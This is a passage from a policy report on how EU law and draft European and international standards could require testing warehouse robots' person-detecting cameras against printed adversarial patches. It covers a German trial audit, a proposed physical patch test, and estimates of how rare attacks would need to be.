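Whether a patch attack is "reasonably foreseeable" is debatable, and no court can rule on it until the duty applies. Published experiments on robot arms and drones make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that nobody could have thought of a patch. It could still argue that a successful attack on its robot was not foreseeable, because most published sign patches failed on production cars. That defence would be weaker if the manufacturer had never tested the robot.

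The regulation also allows for requirements that current technology cannot fully meet, in which case the manufacturer must come as close to the objective as possible. This matters for a camera that must recognise people, because even the best-trained detectors still miss many people when the detectors are attacked.

The regulation requires an outside assessor for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether this includes a detector whose weights stay fixed after training. Manufacturers of other devices that detect people can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The regulation does not cover cars.

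### The European standards are late

A harmonised standard sets out technical steps for meeting a general legal duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its product complies. Following the standard is voluntary, but it often determines what companies test.

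The main document on attacks is *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard written to support Article 15. Under the draft, the developer identifies the system's vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, chooses measures and documents the result. Separate clauses cover preventing and detecting adversarial attacks, responding to them, and testing. The testing part covers the right subjects for a patch test: the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

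The draft's definition of an adversarial example is too narrow to cover patches. It requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, but a patch replaces part of the scene with something plainly visible. The draft also has a broader definition of model evasion, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A developer should therefore test patches as a form of model evasion, but one who wanted to test only faint noise could cite the narrower definition.

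The standard's introduction also states that the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use an alternative if they justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers products as different as chatbots and cameras, but it makes a single pass mark for all products unlikely.

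According to CEN, the European standards body, public comment on the draft closed on 14 July 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) entry lists it as not harmonised. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, agreed to speed up AI standards by skipping the final vote after a positive enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If this applies to prEN 18282, the first edition could keep the narrow definition even if reviewers object to it.

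The robustness standard is further behind than the cybersecurity standard. Serbia's standards institute recorded a joint draft on accuracy and robustness in *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), and the comment period ended in January 2026. The draft's number now belongs to a CEN and CENELEC document on transparency. The German standards body DIN lists robustness and accuracy as separate projects that both began on 4 August 2026. Developers are therefore likely to have a cybersecurity standard before they have an agreed method for measuring robustness.

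### A German trial audit

The most concrete proposal for an assessor comes from Germany, where the Federal Office for Information Security funded a project with the car-parts supplier ZF and the security evaluators at TÜV Informationstechnik. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) present 50 requirements and try three of them on a network that reads road signs.

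For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the test settings, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict. Under Requirement 7, the one that matters for attacks, the system must stay within an "allowed worst-case error". The researchers highly recommend this requirement at all four risk levels of the car standard ISO 26262.

The pass mark in the trial was more than 90% accuracy. The network failed both tests, scoring 79% on 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain and 21% under a PGD attack. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.3. If this is a share of the full colour range, as is usual, the limit is about 77 of 255 levels, a plainly visible change.

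The two results show how much the verdict can depend on the auditor's choices. Rain is not aimed at the network's weaknesses, so the 79% is closer to accuracy under random noise than to a worst case. An auditor who tested with light drizzle might have passed the same network. Alagarswamy and colleagues describe their pass mark as an example and leave experts on each application to set the real value. They also note that physical attacks are a larger threat than the digital one they used, and more important to test.

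The other two requirements in the trial concerned separate data for training and testing, and explanations of the network's decisions. The network passed both, so an audit that left out requirement 7 would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers chose the sign reader from ten possible uses because it was simple to build and attack. They rated detecting pedestrians and other road users as more important for safety but harder to audit. Their plans included trials on real hardware, tests of industrial systems and a formal technical guideline. As of late 2026, the requirements seem to have no legal force.

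### International standards for safety and robustness

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will replace TR 5469, the technical report that discusses adversarial stickers. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. According to the British Standards Institution, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise an AI system, and AI used to design safety functions. An assessor would use it to examine the model's properties and risk factors, the development process, and the architecture around the model.

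It includes only "general considerations" on how security threats affect safety, so it is unlikely to give the assessor a complete patch test. The series was still in preparation in 2026. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains worked examples, and its entry shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* says the standard explains how to select, apply and manage these methods. An assessor would specify which inputs the attacker may produce and which outputs count as safe, then try to prove that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output. The attempt produces a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Certified accuracy is still low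 for object detectors.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, in which the assessor would sample many inputs and estimate how often the network fails. The draft of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* recommends these methods because they explore a wide range of inputs and can reinforce any other robustness assessment. The British Standards Institution published it for comment as a draft international standard in February 2026.

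An assessor who used only proofs and random sampling could get a low certified figure and a high random-noise figure without knowing where between them the true figure lay. An adaptive attack would narrow the range by showing which unproved scenes fail.

### Designing a patch test

An assessor testing a warehouse robot's protective stop against patches would have to decide several details that these documents mostly leave open. The table gives one possible set of choices for a robot that relies on an AI camera to find people. The values are illustrative and do not come from a standard.

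| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Patch size | An A4 sheet, a poster and a printed shirt, all measured in centimetres |
| Placement | On the person, on a box they carry and on the wall behind them |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model, with a separate result for an outsider |
| Attack method | Several methods, adapted to the robot's defences, with a stated computing budget |
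| Physical trials | 59 approaches with the strongest patch, plus controls |
| Pass mark | The robot stops in time in all 59 |
| Expiry | After one year, or earlier if the model changes or a stronger attack appears |

Manufacturers should not choose the patch size, because a robot that withstands an A4 sheet may still miss someone in a printed outfit. Testers should also try the patch in more than one position. In the robot-control tests, a sheet greatly impaired the robot's performance when placed beneath the object but had little effect in one corner of the table, so a test in that corner would have missed most of the problem.

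The main test should give the laboratory full access to the model, which requires the manufacturer to hand over the weights, probably under a confidentiality agreement. A second test without that access can help estimate what an attacker without inside knowledge could do today. It should not determine whether the system passes, because a leaked model or a better transfer attack could quickly make its result obsolete.

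The tester has to adapt the patch to whatever defence the robot uses and report how much computing time the search for the patch took. The retest of the AARD detector with smaller attack steps showed that an attack's settings matter as well as its method.

**Physical trials.** A tester can try thousands of patterns on a computer, but should then print the most effective ones and count how often the robot stops in time. A mannequin can take the person's place. To show with 95% confidence that a patch defeats the robot in at most 5% of approaches, the tester needs 59 independent approaches without a failure. A limit of 1% requires 299. Both are practical in a warehouse. Repeating the runs with a blank sheet and with a random pattern would show how much of any failure comes from the optimised design.

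The tester should choose the strongest patch in one set of trials and measure its effect in another. Suppose 20 patches each cause a failure in 10% of approaches, and the tester tries each one ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one patch will cause three or more failures, and so appear to work at least 30% of the time. Reporting that first result would overstate the robot's failure rate, and testing the chosen patch in new trials corrects this.

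The pass mark should depend on whether the robot stops, not on the boxes its detector draws. Testing the complete robot gives the manufacturer credit for other safeguards, such as a laser scanner.

### A pass mark or a security process

There is a strong case for requiring a worst-case failure rate, or at least the best estimate that an attack can give. Buyers can compare two robots' failure rates under the same attack more easily than they can compare two threat analyses. A company could follow and thoroughly document every step of a security process and still sell a detector that a printed shirt can defeat. Measurement can expose a weakness that other checks miss, as it did with the German sign reader.

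The main objection is that the measured rate goes out of date as attacks improve. Suppose a laboratory's best patch keeps a robot from stopping in 4% of approaches, and the limit is 5%. Six months later, somebody publishes a method that raises the rate to 30%. The robot hasn't changed and still has its certificate. Hardware failure rates don't go out of date in this way, because published research doesn't make relays fail more often.

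Developers can also train for a fixed test. The detectors tuned with KDAT, for instance, resisted existing patches much better than new ones. If a laboratory used the same patches every year, scores could rise while robots stayed almost as easy to fool.

Supporters of a security process would therefore certify how the company deals with threats. Vehicle regulation already does this in part. The UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation includes a certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and a list of threats with countermeasures. Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that the regulation does not cover aspects specific to AI, but a robot maker could apply the same idea to patches. The company would analyse who might attack the robot, watch for new attack methods and incidents, and update the model when necessary.

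Monitoring and updating robots after sale can address attacks that nobody knew about beforehand. But someone must notice the attack, and a robot's ordinary log may not reveal it. Detectors are also harder to fix than ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, whereas retraining a detector against one pattern may leave it vulnerable to the next. If the detector is part of a safety function, the new version may also need a new assessment before anyone can install it.

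Test results go out of date, so they should be dated, but they are still worth having. A car's roadworthiness test also describes its condition on a single day, and drivers repeat it. The security process could determine when a robot needs another test, and the test would show whether the process was working. prEN 18282 could accommodate both, since it has clauses on when to test during a product's life and on acceptance criteria.

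Current law only partly supports an expiry date. Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply can keep selling that model without further certification, as long as its design doesn't change. This exempts the detectors that most need a new patch test, because attackers have had the most time to find ways to defeat an unchanged design. The Machinery Regulation is more helpful, because it lets national authorities order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a machine that presents a risk, even if the machine meets every requirement.

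### How rare would attacks have to be?

Choosing a pass mark requires some idea of how often robots will meet patches. Let $a$ be the share of encounters in which a person has an effective patch, $m_c$ the miss rate without a patch and $m_p$ the miss rate with one. The overall miss rate is

$$(1-a)\,m_c+a\,m_p$$

Attacks cause more than half of all misses when

$$a>\frac{m_c}{m_c+m_p}$$

If a robot misses one person in a million without a patch and 60% of people with one, attacks account for most of the expected misses once more than about 1 encounter in 600,000 involves a patch.

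A fleet of 1,000 robots that run day and night, each approached by ten people an hour, has 87.6 million encounters a year. Without any attack, the robots would miss the person in about 88 of them. Another 146 encounters with a patch would double the number of misses. One worker whose patterned shirt acted as a patch, and who approached robots ten times an hour, would produce 80 such encounters in an eight-hour shift, so two shifts a year would be enough to double the whole fleet's misses.

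The threshold depends heavily on both miss rates.

| Miss rate without a patch | Threshold if the patch works 60% of the time | Threshold if it works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 600,000 encounters | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 50 |

If a camera misses one person in 1,000 without any attack, those misses are a more urgent problem than patches unless attacks are common. As developers improve ordinary detection, even rarer attacks can cause most of the remaining misses. A robot that passed the test in the earlier table, with a failure rate of at most 5%, could encounter about 12 times as many patches before reaching the threshold. The calculation treats every miss as equally harmful, although an attacker could wait until the robot was moving fast or carrying something dangerous.

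Nobody can yet reliably estimate $a$, but the law relies on such estimates. The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of an injury, and prEN 18282 includes the probability of an incident in its definition of cybersecurity risk.

Existing records are of little help. EU member states have to report accidents and serious close calls for certain categories of machine, but these reports would not include cases where a patch worked and nobody was in danger. Some machines that use machine learning will have to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The regulation does not specify that the data include camera images, and it permits this logging only to show an authority that the machine complies.

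A large operator could collect better data. If inspectors examined the images from 1.8 million independent encounters and found no patches, they could conclude with 95% confidence that patches appeared in fewer than 1 in 600,000 encounters. The fleet in the example would produce that many encounters in about a week. In practice, the count would take longer because the same people walk past the same robots every day, so many encounters are not independent. The inspectors would also need a reliable way to recognise patches that look like ordinary clothing.

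Even a perfect count would cover only the past. Somebody could post a working pattern online, and thousands of people could print it within days. Attackers also choose their targets, so a robot with a publicly known weakness would probably encounter more patches than the fleet average. The frequency also differs between sites. A locked factory with 20 employees offers few opportunities, while anyone in the street can walk past a delivery robot in a printed shirt. A manufacturer can measure $m_c$ and estimate $m_p$ before selling the robot, but $a$ depends on who comes near the robot and what they have learned since the sale.
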